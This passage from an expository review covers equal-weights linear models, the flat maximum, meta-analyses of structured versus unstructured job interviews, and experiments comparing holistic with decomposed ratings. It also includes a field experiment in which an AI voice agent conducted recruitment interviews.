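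He also concluded that linear models fit almost anyone's ratings well, so a good fit is poor evidence that the expert is actually weighing and adding cues.

### The flat maximum

The exact weights matter little, as an example with two uncorrelated, standardised cues, x and y, shows. Suppose the best formula is x + 2y, but an expert reverses the weights and uses 2x + y. The covariance of the two totals is 2 + 2 = 4, and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.80. Despite a rather bad mistake about the weights, the expert still ranks people much as the best formula does.

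In any group of people, a sum's validity equals the validity of the best-weighted sum multiplied by the correlation between the two sums. Suppose x and y are uncorrelated scores on the same scale, and the best-weighted sum, x + 2y, has a validity of 0.50. Then 2x + y has a validity of 0.40. The equal-weights sum, x + y, correlates 0.95 with x + 2y, so its validity is about 0.47. Using equal weights instead of estimating the best ones therefore lowers validity only slightly. In Dawes's Oregon data, equal weights reached 0.48 and the best weights 0.54, so the two sums must have correlated about 0.89.

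Near the best weights, changing the weights barely changes a formula's accuracy. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum. Accuracy changes even less when the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are. For example, if x and y have equal variance and correlate 0.5, then 2x + y and x + 2y correlate 0.93, even though their weights are reversed.

All this assumes that adding is the right thing to do in the first place, and in many fields the truth is more complicated. Perhaps a student succeeds only if both ability and motivation are above some minimum, so that a great deal of one cannot make up for too little of the other. Dawes argues that a sum still does well as long as more of each cue is never worse, whatever the values of the others. Errors in the cues help too. An applicant who scores just below the minimum on an ability test may really be above it, while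 a very high score on motivation makes it more certain that the motivation is genuine. High scores on one cue should therefore compensate partly for low scores on another, even if the underlying qualities do not compensate for each other. The ellipse study is an example of a sum fitting a rule that isn't a sum. The experimenters computed the values by multiplying the three features in pairs and adding the products, and an equal-weights sum still reached 0.97. (The rule treated all three features alike, so equal weights had an advantage there that they would not have everywhere.)

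### The formula for equal weights

Suppose a sum uses m standardised cues whose average validity is v and whose average correlation with one another is r. Then

validity of the equal-weights sum = v × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

The sum of four cues, each with a validity of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2 with the others, has a validity of 0.3 × √(4 / 1.6), or about 0.47. The sum's validity rises to 0.60 if the cues are uncorrelated and stays at 0.3 if they are perfectly correlated, because four copies of one cue contain no more information than one. So long as the cues have positive validity and are not all copies of one another, the sum is more valid than the average cue in it.

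The same formula explains why equal weights had to beat the random ones in Dawes's table. Each of the 10,000 random models can be treated as a cue, and each has positive validity because its signs are right. Across that many draws, each original cue gets about the same total weight, so the average of the random models is essentially the equal-weights model. Its validity must exceed the average validity of the random models, just as the validity of a sum exceeds the average validity of its cues. A particular random model may still do better by luck, but nobody would know in advance which one.

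### When to be careful

Dawes's rule of thumb is to fit the weights only when there are at least 15 or 20 past cases for every cue. With fewer, the fitted weights pick up too many chance patterns in the sample. The results in the table mostly fit this rule. Goldberg had 861 profiles and 11 scales, about 78 profiles per scale, and fitted weights beat equal ones, 0.46 to 0.34. The Illinois studies had 9 students per cue, and equal weights predicted better. The Oregon faculty ratings had about 18 cases per cue when Dawes fitted weights to half the sample, so the two methods should have been close. Equal weights were ahead by 0.10, though that may be chance. A company that hires five middle managers a year and scores them on four attributes would need at least 12 years to collect enough cases, if the job stayed the same.

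Sometimes there are no outcome data for fitting weights. Dawes wanted his department to admit students who would achieve "professional self-actualization", which nobody could measure until at least 20 years after the doctorate. He was fairly confident that it would correlate with intelligence, past accomplishment and the "ability to snow one's colleagues", for which he had GRE scores, grades and letters of recommendation, respectively. Adding these up requires only a belief about whether each one rises or falls with the outcome. Equal weights are also a natural compromise when people cannot agree on what matters most, as in a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use.

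A wrong sign does much more damage than a wrong weight. If two uncorrelated cues are equally valid and you subtract one by mistake, the validity of the total falls to zero. Weights also start to matter when the cues are negatively correlated. If x and y correlate −0.5, the totals x + 2y and 2x + y correlate only 0.50. Selection can easily produce negative correlations. A university that admits people on a mixture of test scores and grades will take few who are weak on both, so the admitted students with low test scores will tend to have high grades. Equal weights may therefore be least safe when a committee is choosing from a shortlist.

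Adding useless cues also lowers the validity of a sum. If four uncorrelated cues each have a validity of 0.3, their sum has a validity of 0.60. Adding a fifth uncorrelated cue with no validity lowers that to 0.54, and the fifth cue would need a validity of about 0.14 to keep it at 0.60. Goldberg's data seem to include a real example. An equal-weights sum of all 11 MMPI scales had a validity of 0.34, while the five-scale formula, which also weights its scales equally apart from sign, had 0.44. Some of the difference may arise because Goldberg searched many formulas to find that one. Still, leaving out six scales seems to have mattered more than fine-tuning the weights. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the hard part is choosing the variables, and that after that you only need to be able to add.

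Dawes knew of only one published dispute about models of judges, and it arose from the shape of the cues' distributions. In 1976 Robert Libby gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly and the models of the officers classified 43.3 correctly. The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Libby suggested that the officers were highly skilled and that bankruptcy was an unusually clear outcome.

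Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed, which can let a few firms with extreme values dominate the weights in a linear model. He rescaled the ratios to a normal shape, rebuilt the models and got the opposite result, with 72% of the models beating their officers. The reanalysis is reasonable, but whether the models or the officers won depended on a technical choice made after the first result was known. In Libby's own analysis the margin was only about one firm in 60. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 firms correctly. Nine of the 43 officers beat that score and three matched it, a better result for experts than the Illinois judges achieved.

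### The biopsies again

Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease fits this account only in part. All the patients had died by the time of the analysis, so Einhorn knew how long each had lived. The features that the doctors coded in each biopsy predicted survival, but the doctors' overall severity ratings did not, and some of the ratings' correlations with survival had the wrong sign.

The flat maximum makes the failure of the overall ratings more puzzling, because even badly chosen weights should have produced some validity if the doctors had combined the right features with the right signs. So they must have made a worse mistake than misjudging the weights. They may have misunderstood the direction of some features, been very inconsistent, or relied on things in the biopsy that had nothing to do with survival. If the signs were the problem, an equal-weights sum using the signs the doctors believed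 in could have failed too. Dawes describes only a regression, which estimates the signs from the data.

Oncologists later adopted a simple sum for the same disease. The prognostic score, described in ESMO's *Hasenclever Index for Hodgkin's Disease*, counts how many of seven adverse factors a patient has at diagnosis, including low albumin, low haemoglobin and being male. The researchers selected factors whose separate effects were similar in size. Low albumin multiplies the risk by 1.49, for example, and low haemoglobin by 1.35. They needed a large amount of outcome data to find the factors and the direction of each one's effect, but could then ignore the small differences in weight.

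*Making decisions from an interview* (2000) tested Einhorn's idea on a large set of structured interviews with known outcomes. Combining the interviewers' separate ratings by rule predicted the outcome better than their overall judgment did. Using both was the most accurate, so the overall judgment contained information that the separate ratings had missed. This result is milder than the one from the biopsies, and it means a committee has a reason to record its overall impression as one more score.

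### Errors that averaging leaves in

So far the cues have been numbers such as GRE scores, which applicants can't raise by talking persuasively. Committees usually have to produce the scores themselves, by reading and listening, so the errors in those scores may have a common source. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of several judges will repeat any misconception the judges share. Similarly, adding up several scores from one judge will not remove an error that the scores share.

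Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a judge scores a candidate on four attributes and that a good impression adds one point to every score it affects. Each score also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging the four scores cuts that standard deviation to 0.75. The good impression still raises the average by a full point if it affects all four scores, but by only 0.25 if it affects one.

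The table applies this to a charming candidate and an equally good one who makes no special impression. The last row is for a judge who gives one overall rating, with the same random error of 1.5 and the same extra point. The squared error is the average for the charming candidate, which equals the square of the push plus the square of the random error.

| Scores the impression reaches | Push on the result | Random error | Squared error | Chance that the charming candidate ranks higher |
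|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of four | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 50% |
| One of four | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 59% |
| Two of four | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 68% |
| Three of four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 76% |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.56 | 83% |
| One overall rating | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 68% |

Separate scores are more accurate than the overall rating in every row. But they improve the less charming candidate's odds only if the impression affects fewer than two of the four scores. With two, the odds are the same as for an overall rating, and with three or four they are worse, because there is less random error to mask the effect of charm. In general, the break-even point is the square root of the number of attributes, so a form with nine attributes breaks even at three. Splitting a judgment more finely therefore helps that candidate only if the impression cannot affect the added attributes.

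Changing the weights can also help, and because of the flat maximum it reduces validity only slightly. Suppose that the four cues are uncorrelated and equally valid, and that charm affects only the interview score, raising it by one point. Halving the interview's weight cuts the resulting rise in the weighted average from 0.25 to 0.14 and lowers the total's validity by about 3%. But if the same judge produces all four scores after the same charming conversation, and the impression raises each by one point, the weighted average rises by a full point whatever the weights.

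## Job interviews and later performance

Personnel psychologists have studied job interviews for about a century, and they mostly agree that structure improves them. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, counted 12 meta-analyses, all of which favoured structured interviews over unstructured ones. Researchers agree much less about how large the advantage is and which part of the structure produces it.

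### What makes an interview structured

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask during the conversation and forms an impression of the applicant. A call centre using a structured interview to find people who can handle complaints might instead ask every applicant the same question, about a time when they had to calm an angry customer. The interviewer scores the answer on an anchored scale, which describes what an answer at each level looks like. An applicant who blamed the customer might get 1, one who apologised and passed the call on 3, and one who found the fault and fixed it 5. The interviewer writes the score down before asking the next question, and prompts as little as possible so that nobody gets extra help.

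In 1997 Campion, Palmer and Campion listed 15 components of interview structure, seven about the interview's content and eight about its evaluation. Levashina and colleagues checked how many of these appeared in 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010.

| Component | Type | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Better types of question, such as questions about past behaviour | Content | 78% |
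| Same questions for every applicant | Content | 74% |
| Questions drawn from an analysis of the job | Content | 71% |
| Limited prompting and follow-up | Content | 27% |
| Longer interview or more questions | Content | 19% |
| Control over what else interviewers know about the applicant | Content | 17% |
| No questions from the applicant until afterwards | Content | 6% |
| A rating for each answer, or several scales | Evaluation | 71% |
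| Anchored rating scales | Evaluation | 66% |
| Interviewer training | Evaluation | 52% |
| Several interviewers | Evaluation | 45% |
| Detailed notes | Evaluation | 19% |
| Same interviewers for every applicant | Evaluation | 13% |
| Combination of the ratings by rule | Evaluation | 11% |
| No discussion of applicants between interviews | Evaluation | 4% |

The average interview had about six of the 15 components. Some authors probably left components out of their descriptions, so the true figures may be higher. Still, two of the components that matter most for decomposed judgment, combining ratings by rule and banning discussion of applicants between interviews, are among the rarest. Interviews that researchers call structured typically have preset, job-related questions and a rating for each answer, but the interviewer may well combine those ratings by judgment.

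### Validity among the people who got the job

A company only learns how well people perform if it hires them. Suppose eight applicants score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in an interview. If all of them were hired, their performance scores would be 2, 3, 1, 4, 6, 7, 5 and 8, in the same order. The interview's validity, meaning the correlation between the two sets of scores, would be 0.86. If the company hires only the top four interviewees, the correlation among them is 0.40. The interview is as good as before, but the correlation is lower because the company has no performance scores for the applicants it rejected. Psychologists call this range restriction.

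Researchers can occasionally see how rejected applicants go on to perform. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes a case from 1979, when the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. By the end of medical training and one postgraduate year, they did not differ meaningfully from the students admitted initially in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

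Usually researchers have to estimate what they cannot see. Write r for the validity among employees, and U for the standard deviation of interview scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If the company hired on the interview score alone, then

validity among applicants = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If interview scores are normally distributed and a company hires the top-scoring half of applicants, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is about 60% of that among all applicants. The ratio of the applicants' standard deviation to that of the hires, U, is therefore about 1.67. Correcting for this range restriction raises an observed validity of 0.33 to 0.50. When the company also considers test scores, references or other information, the restriction is indirect and needs a different formula.

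Researchers make a second correction because supervisors' ratings of performance are noisy. They divide the validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a typical reliability of 0.60, a validity of 0.33 becomes 0.43. Most published validities for interviews are therefore estimates of how well the interview would predict perfectly measured performance among all applicants, and they depend a good deal on the corrections.

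### Older and newer estimates

McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, pooled 245 validity coefficients from 86,311 people. They estimated that structured interviews predicted job performance with a validity of 0.44, and unstructured interviews with a validity of 0.33. For performance in training, unstructured interviews were slightly ahead, at 0.36 to 0.34. A 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, cited more than 6,500 times, put the validities for job performance at 0.51 for structured and 0.38 for unstructured interviews.

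Schmidt later doubted that the gap was real. In 2006 he and Huy Le reanalysed the 1994 data with a formula that corrects for indirect range restriction, and got 0.44 and 0.41. In *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013) added that studies with disappointing results for structured interviews seem to be missing from the record, which would make structured interviews look better than they are. They found no such pattern for unstructured interviews.

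Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that the usual corrections were much too large. Predictive studies test applicants and later measure the performance of those hired, while concurrent studies test existing employees. Normally, only predictive studies provide data on how much narrower the spread of scores is among employees than among applicants, and meta-analysts had been applying that figure to every study. But about 80% of the studies are concurrent, and their employees were hired by some other route, so the spread of their scores on the new test is usually not much narrower. If employees' scores are spread 95% as widely as applicants', an observed validity of 0.33 is corrected to 0.35, whereas the figure from a predictive study could raise it to 0.50.

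Sackett and colleagues made no correction for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for one. Most estimates fell by 0.10 to 0.20.

| Estimate for job performance | Structured | Unstructured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues, 1994 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Le and Schmidt, 2006 (the 1994 data again) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

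Structured interviews now rank first among the selection methods in the comparison, mainly because the estimates for the others fell further. The estimate for tests of general cognitive ability dropped from 0.51 to 0.31, and the estimate for work samples, in which applicants carry out part of the job, dropped from 0.54 to 0.33. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) lowered the estimate for cognitive ability again, to 0.23, after a new meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, but left the interview figures unchanged.

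If interview scores and job performance are both normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants is the better worker about 64% of the time when the interview's validity is 0.42, and 56% of the time when it is 0.19.

### The argument about corrections

The critics think Sackett and colleagues went too far the other way. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) identifies conditions under which range restriction matters in concurrent studies too. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, a commentary from the same debate, defends using standard deviations from concurrent studies. It points out that a workforce can be missing people at both ends of the scale, for example because weak applicants aren't hired and very strong ones may take better offers elsewhere.

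Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can be large in a concurrent study, but they calculate that this requires the company to have hired on something that correlates at least 0.70 with the new test and to have taken no more than about one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study meets both conditions.

Interviews seem to me the most likely exception, since almost every employee had one before being hired. If the old interview and the new one measure the same thing, the range restriction could be considerable. But two unstructured interviews by different people would have to agree very closely to correlate at 0.70, and such interviews are notorious for disagreeing. I therefore think Sackett and colleagues are closer to the truth, although 0.19 may be somewhat low. The structured interview has the higher validity in all four rows of the table, but the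 size of its lead depends on the corrections, ranging from a trivial difference to more than double the validity of the unstructured interview.

Structured interviews also vary widely in validity. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% have validities between 0.18 and 0.66, so about one in ten would do no better than the average unstructured interview. Scored questionnaires about a person's background have a lower average validity, 0.38, but the bottom of their range is higher, at 0.26, so a cautious employer might prefer them.

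### Interviews with random answers

An interview can be valid without improving an employer's decision, because the interviewer may already have had better information. Dana and colleagues tested this by having students predict other students' grades.

In their first study, 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Five students worked as interviewees, two of them for two semesters, so there were seven averages to predict. The interviewers knew the student's age, subject, year and courses. Before making a prediction, they also saw the student's earlier grade average, which the experimenters told them was the best statistical predictor available. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not met, using the same kind of background information.

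There were three types of interview. Some interviewers could ask anything they liked. Others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and got truthful replies. A third group had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, their interviewees secretly began to answer at random. They answered yes if the first letters of the last two words of the question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. For example, they would answer yes to "Do you like maths?" whatever they thought of maths, because L and M are both in the first half.

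None of the interviews in which interviewees answered at random broke down. The interviewers in this group agreed as strongly as the others that they could infer a lot about the person, and they rated the information they got slightly more highly (3.31 on a 4-point scale, against 3.00 for truthful answers and 3.12 for free conversation). Their predictions had a validity of 0.42, compared with 0.20 and 0.29 in the other two groups, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

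In the second study, 64 other students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. There were eight new interviewees, and this time the random answers lasted the whole interview. The table gives the validities for both studies.

| Basis of the prediction | Study 1: conducted the interview | Study 2: watched a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone, with no judge | 0.65 | 0.37 |
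| Judge without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Judge with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In the first study, the interview halved the validity of the students' predictions. Dana and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that irrelevant details draw attention away from the one good cue. In the second study, the interview made no difference, perhaps because those eight people's earlier grades predicted less well. With both studies combined, interviews still lowered accuracy significantly, but the result is based on 15 semester averages, so I would not rely on its exact size.

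The finding about impressions is more robust. After watching the recordings, the students learned that half contained random answers, and guessed which kind they had seen. They correctly identified 29 of the 32 truthful interviews, but also took 19 of the 32 random ones for truthful. In a third study, 169 students read about the methods and ranked them by how much each would help them predict accurately. Of these students, 57% ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

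Dana and colleagues attribute this to sensemaking, the ability to build a coherent story out of almost anything. They describe a woman who thought she was five minutes early for a job interview but was 25 minutes late. Nobody on the panel asked her about it, and she got an offer on the spot. One member had been particularly impressed by how composed she was after arriving late.

The conditions were unusually bad for interviews, because few employers have a single cue as good as earlier grades and the interviewers were untrained undergraduates, not professional recruiters. None of the groups used a structured interview. Even the interviewers who asked yes-or-no questions chose their own, and everyone ended with one overall prediction. The experiments therefore show how easily interviewers form a confident impression without useful information, but not whether preset questions or separate scores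 would have prevented it. In a later newspaper article, Dana wrote that asking all candidates the same questions makes interviews more reliable and "modestly more predictive" of job success.

### A field experiment with an AI interviewer

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that varied who asked the questions. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025 the company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and the remaining 13,396 to a choice between the two.

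The AI agent and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, which had up to 14 topics in a fixed order and allowed follow-up questions. At the start, the AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test, scored the interview and decided whether to make an offer.

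| Outcome | AI interviewer compared with human interviewer |
|---|---|
| Job offer | 12% more likely (9.73% of applicants against 8.70%) |
| Started the job | 18% more likely |
| Still employed after a month | 17% more likely |

The company's recruiters had mostly expected the AI to do no better than they did. The larger number of new employees does not seem to have come from a lower hiring standard. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there a month later. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

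They attribute the gains to consistency. Recruiters who are supposed to follow the same guide depart from it in different ways, which adds noise to the information they collect. The AI departed from it less while still responding to what each applicant said. The transcripts partly support this explanation. The AI covered more topics on average, but the share of interviews that counted as comprehensive rose only from 39% to 42%. The voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the call because they did not want to talk to a machine.

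Replacing the human interviewer with an AI also changed two other things, either of which could account for some of the improvement. Recruiters scored the interviews they had conducted themselves, but they scored the AI's interviews from a recording and transcript. This separation might have helped by itself, because the recruiter had not come to like the applicant over a 15-minute conversation. Recruiters also gave the language test more weight, and the interview less, when they knew that an AI had asked the questions.

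The experiment provides evidence about collecting information uniformly but little about decomposed judgment, because recruiters in every group scored the whole interview on a single three-point scale. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of AI recruitment systems, warns that a fluent conversation can still reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. Jabarian and Henkel did not compare equally able applicants who differed in how well they talked.

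### Which component does the work?

To find out how one component of an interview affects its validity, researchers would have to change that component, keep the others fixed and compare the scores with later performance. Few have done so. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, a 2023 reply to Sackett and colleagues, call the choice of components an important but "largely unexplored" source of the variation in validity.

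The best evidence is for combining ratings by rule, which beat the interviewers' overall judgment in *Making decisions from an interview*. Both methods used the same interviews, so different questions cannot explain the result.

The evidence on the number and timing of ratings is only suggestive, and it concerns bias, not validity. Levashina and colleagues pooled studies of structured interviews and found that women and members of racial minorities got ratings 0.20 standard deviations lower on average in 11 studies from before 1996. The gap had disappeared in 10 later studies, some of which also covered applicants with disabilities. Interviewers in the older studies more often rated applicants at the end instead of after each question, though the interviews did not have significantly fewer components of structure. Rating each answer immediately may therefore reduce the influence of general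 impressions. But much else changed over those decades, including attitudes to women and minorities, and the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the difference.

A 2004 study by Kutcher and Bragger of bias against overweight applicants comes closer to separating the components. Structuring the questions reduced the bias, and structuring the evaluation as well eliminated it. This is some evidence that how interviewers score matters as well as what they ask. The study didn't test the parts of structured evaluation separately, so the effect could come from the anchored scales, the separate ratings or both.

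Researchers have also studied additions to the standard list. Brtek and Motowidlo found in 2002 that interviews are more valid when interviewers have to account for how they conduct them. Telling applicants what the questions measure raised their scores in four studies, and in one it also improved reliability and validity. I know of no comparable test where the only change was asking everyone the same questions. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment comes closest, with the complications already mentioned.

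Structured interviews also tend to ask about different things. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that validity depends on how closely the interview matches what the job demands. An earlier meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues had concluded that structured interviews do better partly because they focus on qualities more strongly related to performance. A call centre that bases its questions on the job, asking about angry customers instead of hobbies, will predict performance better even if the interviewer gives only one overall rating. Some of the gap between 0.19 and 0.42 is probably due to this difference in questions rather than to how the answers are scored.

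Hough and Oswald also note that most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which can depend on how much the supervisor likes the employee. If a likeable applicant gets a high score in the interview and later a high rating from the boss, this raises the correlation between the two, and so the interview's measured validity, even if likeability had no effect on the work.

Huffcutt and Murphy think that fluent speakers have an advantage in structured interviews, even when interviewers use carefully written scales. Their example is an excellent tax accountant who seems a little distant and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival. A structured interview could lead to the wrong choice here and still be much more valid on average than an unstructured one, because its questions are more relevant and its scores less noisy. The studies behind these averages changed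 the questions, the scales and the number of ratings together, so the higher validity of structured interviews does not establish that scoring each answer separately would have helped the accountant.

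## Experiments that compare one overall rating with separate ratings

Some experiments isolate the effect of the rating form, which most interview studies do not. Every rater judges the same material, such as a recorded lecture or a student essay, but one group gives a single overall rating and the other scores several attributes. Most of these experiments measured agreement between raters. A few compared the ratings with an outcome or with expert opinion, and very few introduced an irrelevant influence to see which group's ratings it affected less.

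### Agreement between raters

The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, once refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals attribute by attribute, because nobody had compared that format with a single overall rating on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) set out to make that comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. People rated convention talks, giving either one overall rating or a separate rating on each of five attributes. Raters who gave separate ratings agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four and over all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters, agreement was again higher for separate ratings, but not significantly.

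Averaging five ratings removes some noise, so some gain in agreement was to be expected. The separate ratings also varied less in 35 of the 43 sessions that Arkes and colleagues compared. That could mean less noise, or that raters pushed every speaker towards the middle of the scale. The better agreement points to less noise, because flattening the real differences between talks would have lowered reliability. The experiments measured agreement and not accuracy, because nobody knew which talks were good.

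Separate ratings can increase agreement without increasing accuracy. In *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, 115 employees described their own jobs on 13 scales, on two occasions. They agreed more with one another when they made separate ratings and a formula combined them. But their overall ratings were just as stable from one occasion to the next, and just as close to job analysts' and supervisors' ratings.

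*Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990) had people rate videotaped lectures at three levels of detail, and found that breaking the judgment down increased both accuracy and agreement between raters. Accuracy in such studies usually means closeness to scores that experts settled on after studying the tapes. Some raters estimated how often the lecturer did something well or badly, instead of marking a point on a scale. This made no difference, so the gain did not come from making the ratings more concrete.

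Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, tested how consistent each person's judgments were. In two of their three experiments, people rated colleges described by four cues, both overall and cue by cue, and also chose between pairs of colleges. The cues explained more of the variation in the combined separate ratings than in the overall ratings, but this was almost guaranteed because the combined ratings depend on little except the cues. The choices between pairs are a better test. They agreed more closely with rankings built from the separate ratings than with the overall ratings, although in the second experiment this held for a set of 10 colleges and not for a set of 60. There is no correct ranking of colleges, so these experiments could not show which method was more accurate.

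### One reader for each attribute

In all these experiments the same person scored every attribute. A committee could instead give each attribute to a different reader. Suppose four readers have to score 20 applications on four attributes. Each reader could score five applications on all four attributes, or all 20 applications on one attribute. Either way, each reader gives 20 scores.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons to expect the second arrangement to do better. A reader who has seen 20 essays knows more about what a good essay looks like in this pool than one who has seen five. The committee can shuffle the order of applications separately for each attribute, so that no applicant always comes last, when the reader is tired. And someone who reads only the research statements never sees the applicant's name, school or photograph, which might influence the score. Wang and colleagues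 tested only the first of these claims on people.

In one experiment, researchers told 200 online workers that 1,000 job applicants had scores between 0 and 300. Each worker saw either 5 or 20 of the scores and tried to place each one in the right fifth of the pool. The workers were not told that all the scores lay between 200 and 300, with a typical applicant around 230, so they could not know at first that a 235 was fairly ordinary. Workers who saw 5 scores were off by 1.14 fifths on average, barely better than the 1.2 they would have averaged by always choosing the middle fifth. Those who saw 20 were off by 0.84.

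Workers in the larger group also corrected their early answers after seeing later scores, but their final error was still higher on the first five applicants (0.95) than on the last five (0.74). A simulated reader who remembers every score and sorts them perfectly does better. Its error falls roughly with the square root of the number of applicants, so seeing four times as many would halve it. The real workers' error fell by about a quarter.

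This experiment measured only how accurately workers could place a number within a group of numbers. They had no essay to interpret and no applicant they might like, so it tests whether people learn a scale by using it.

Readers who take one whole application at a time can save time by stopping early on weak ones. Wang and colleagues simulated this shortcut for 200 applicants with two attributes each. When the two attributes are strongly correlated, the shortcut saves a lot of reading and rarely loses the best applicant. It works less well the more independent the attributes are.

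They modeled bias mathematically. Suppose one reader is fair and the other gives zero to everyone from a disadvantaged group that makes up half the applicants. Each applicant has two attributes of equal quality, and the committee wants the single best person. When each application goes to a single reader, the committee misses the best applicant only if that person is from the disadvantaged group (probability 1/2) and is assigned to the biased reader (1/2), so the error rate is 1/4.

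If the readers split the attributes, every disadvantaged applicant gets one fair score and one zero, and therefore half the deserved total. The best disadvantaged applicant then wins only if they are more than twice as good as the best applicant from the other group, which happens with probability p. The committee's error rate is 1/2 − p, so splitting is better only if p is above 1/4. This requires a pool in which a few applicants are much better than the rest. When the serious candidates are roughly comparable, the biased reader does more damage if the work is split, because the bias then affects every disadvantaged applicant instead of half of them.

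This is the extreme case. When the biased reader discounts only one of the two attributes, splitting is never worse, however large the discount is. In simulations with 20 attributes, splitting also did better when the bias was mild, when most applicants belonged to the disadvantaged group and when the attributes were highly correlated.

Wang and colleagues assumed the bias in these calculations rather than observing it in people. Their most important hypothesis for resisting a good impression, that readers cannot be swayed by what they never see, is also untested. They support it with the history of orchestra auditions. In the 1970s and 1980s, many orchestras put candidates behind a screen, but the sound of high heels on the wooden stage still revealed which candidates were women, so some orchestras laid a carpet.

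### Expert raters with fewer things to watch

Tavares, Sadowski and Eva (2018), in *Asking for Less and Getting More*, tried a similar division of labour with experienced raters. Eighty-seven paramedic educators watched four nine-minute videos, each showing a different paramedic treating a heart patient who was getting worse while two first responders quarrelled nearby. One group rated all six attributes, including decision making, communication and procedural skill. The others rated only two each, and the researchers combined scores from three raters to make each complete set.

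| Measure | One rater, six attributes | Three raters, two attributes each |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability between raters | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Overall reliability | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Average number of comments per candidate | 27.7 | 42.9 |
| Raters or sets that left out an attribute in their comments at least once | 16 of 23 | 5 of 21 |

Tavares and colleagues conclude that raters with too much to watch stop noticing things. The comments partly support this, since most people who had to cover all six attributes neglected at least one. But the ratings in the second column come from three people per candidate, compared with one in the first column. By the standard formula for pooling raters, averaging the scores of three people who each rated all six attributes should raise reliability from 0.58 to about 0.81. So most or all of the gain in reliability may come from having three people watch each video.

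The two groups gave each candidate almost the same average score, and the videos showed that about 3% of the comments in each group were false. The study measured agreement and the amount of feedback, and provides no evidence that either arrangement made the scores more accurate.

### Overall score first or last

If one person gives both kinds of score, the order might matter. People who grade writing have traditionally given the overall score first, so that the separate scores don't influence it. Advocates of structured decisions recommend giving it last, because an early overall judgment could influence all the separate scores.

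Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order*, compared giving the overall score first with giving the attribute scores first, using 257 pieces of writing by American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Trained teachers scored each piece from 1 to 6 overall and on six attributes, such as organization, word choice and conventions (grammar, spelling and punctuation). Another group gave only overall scores, and another gave only attribute scores.

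| Average score | Attributes first | Overall first | Only one kind of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.00 | 2.77 | 2.79 |
| Mean of the six attributes | 3.11 | 2.86 | 2.81 |
| Ideas | 3.22 | 2.89 | 2.88 |
| Conventions | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

Teachers gave higher overall scores when they scored the separate attributes first. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that teachers who go through the attributes look for evidence of accomplishment in each one, find some, and give the pupil the benefit of the doubt. They recommend giving the overall score first, because this order reproduces the scores of teachers who gave only an overall score.

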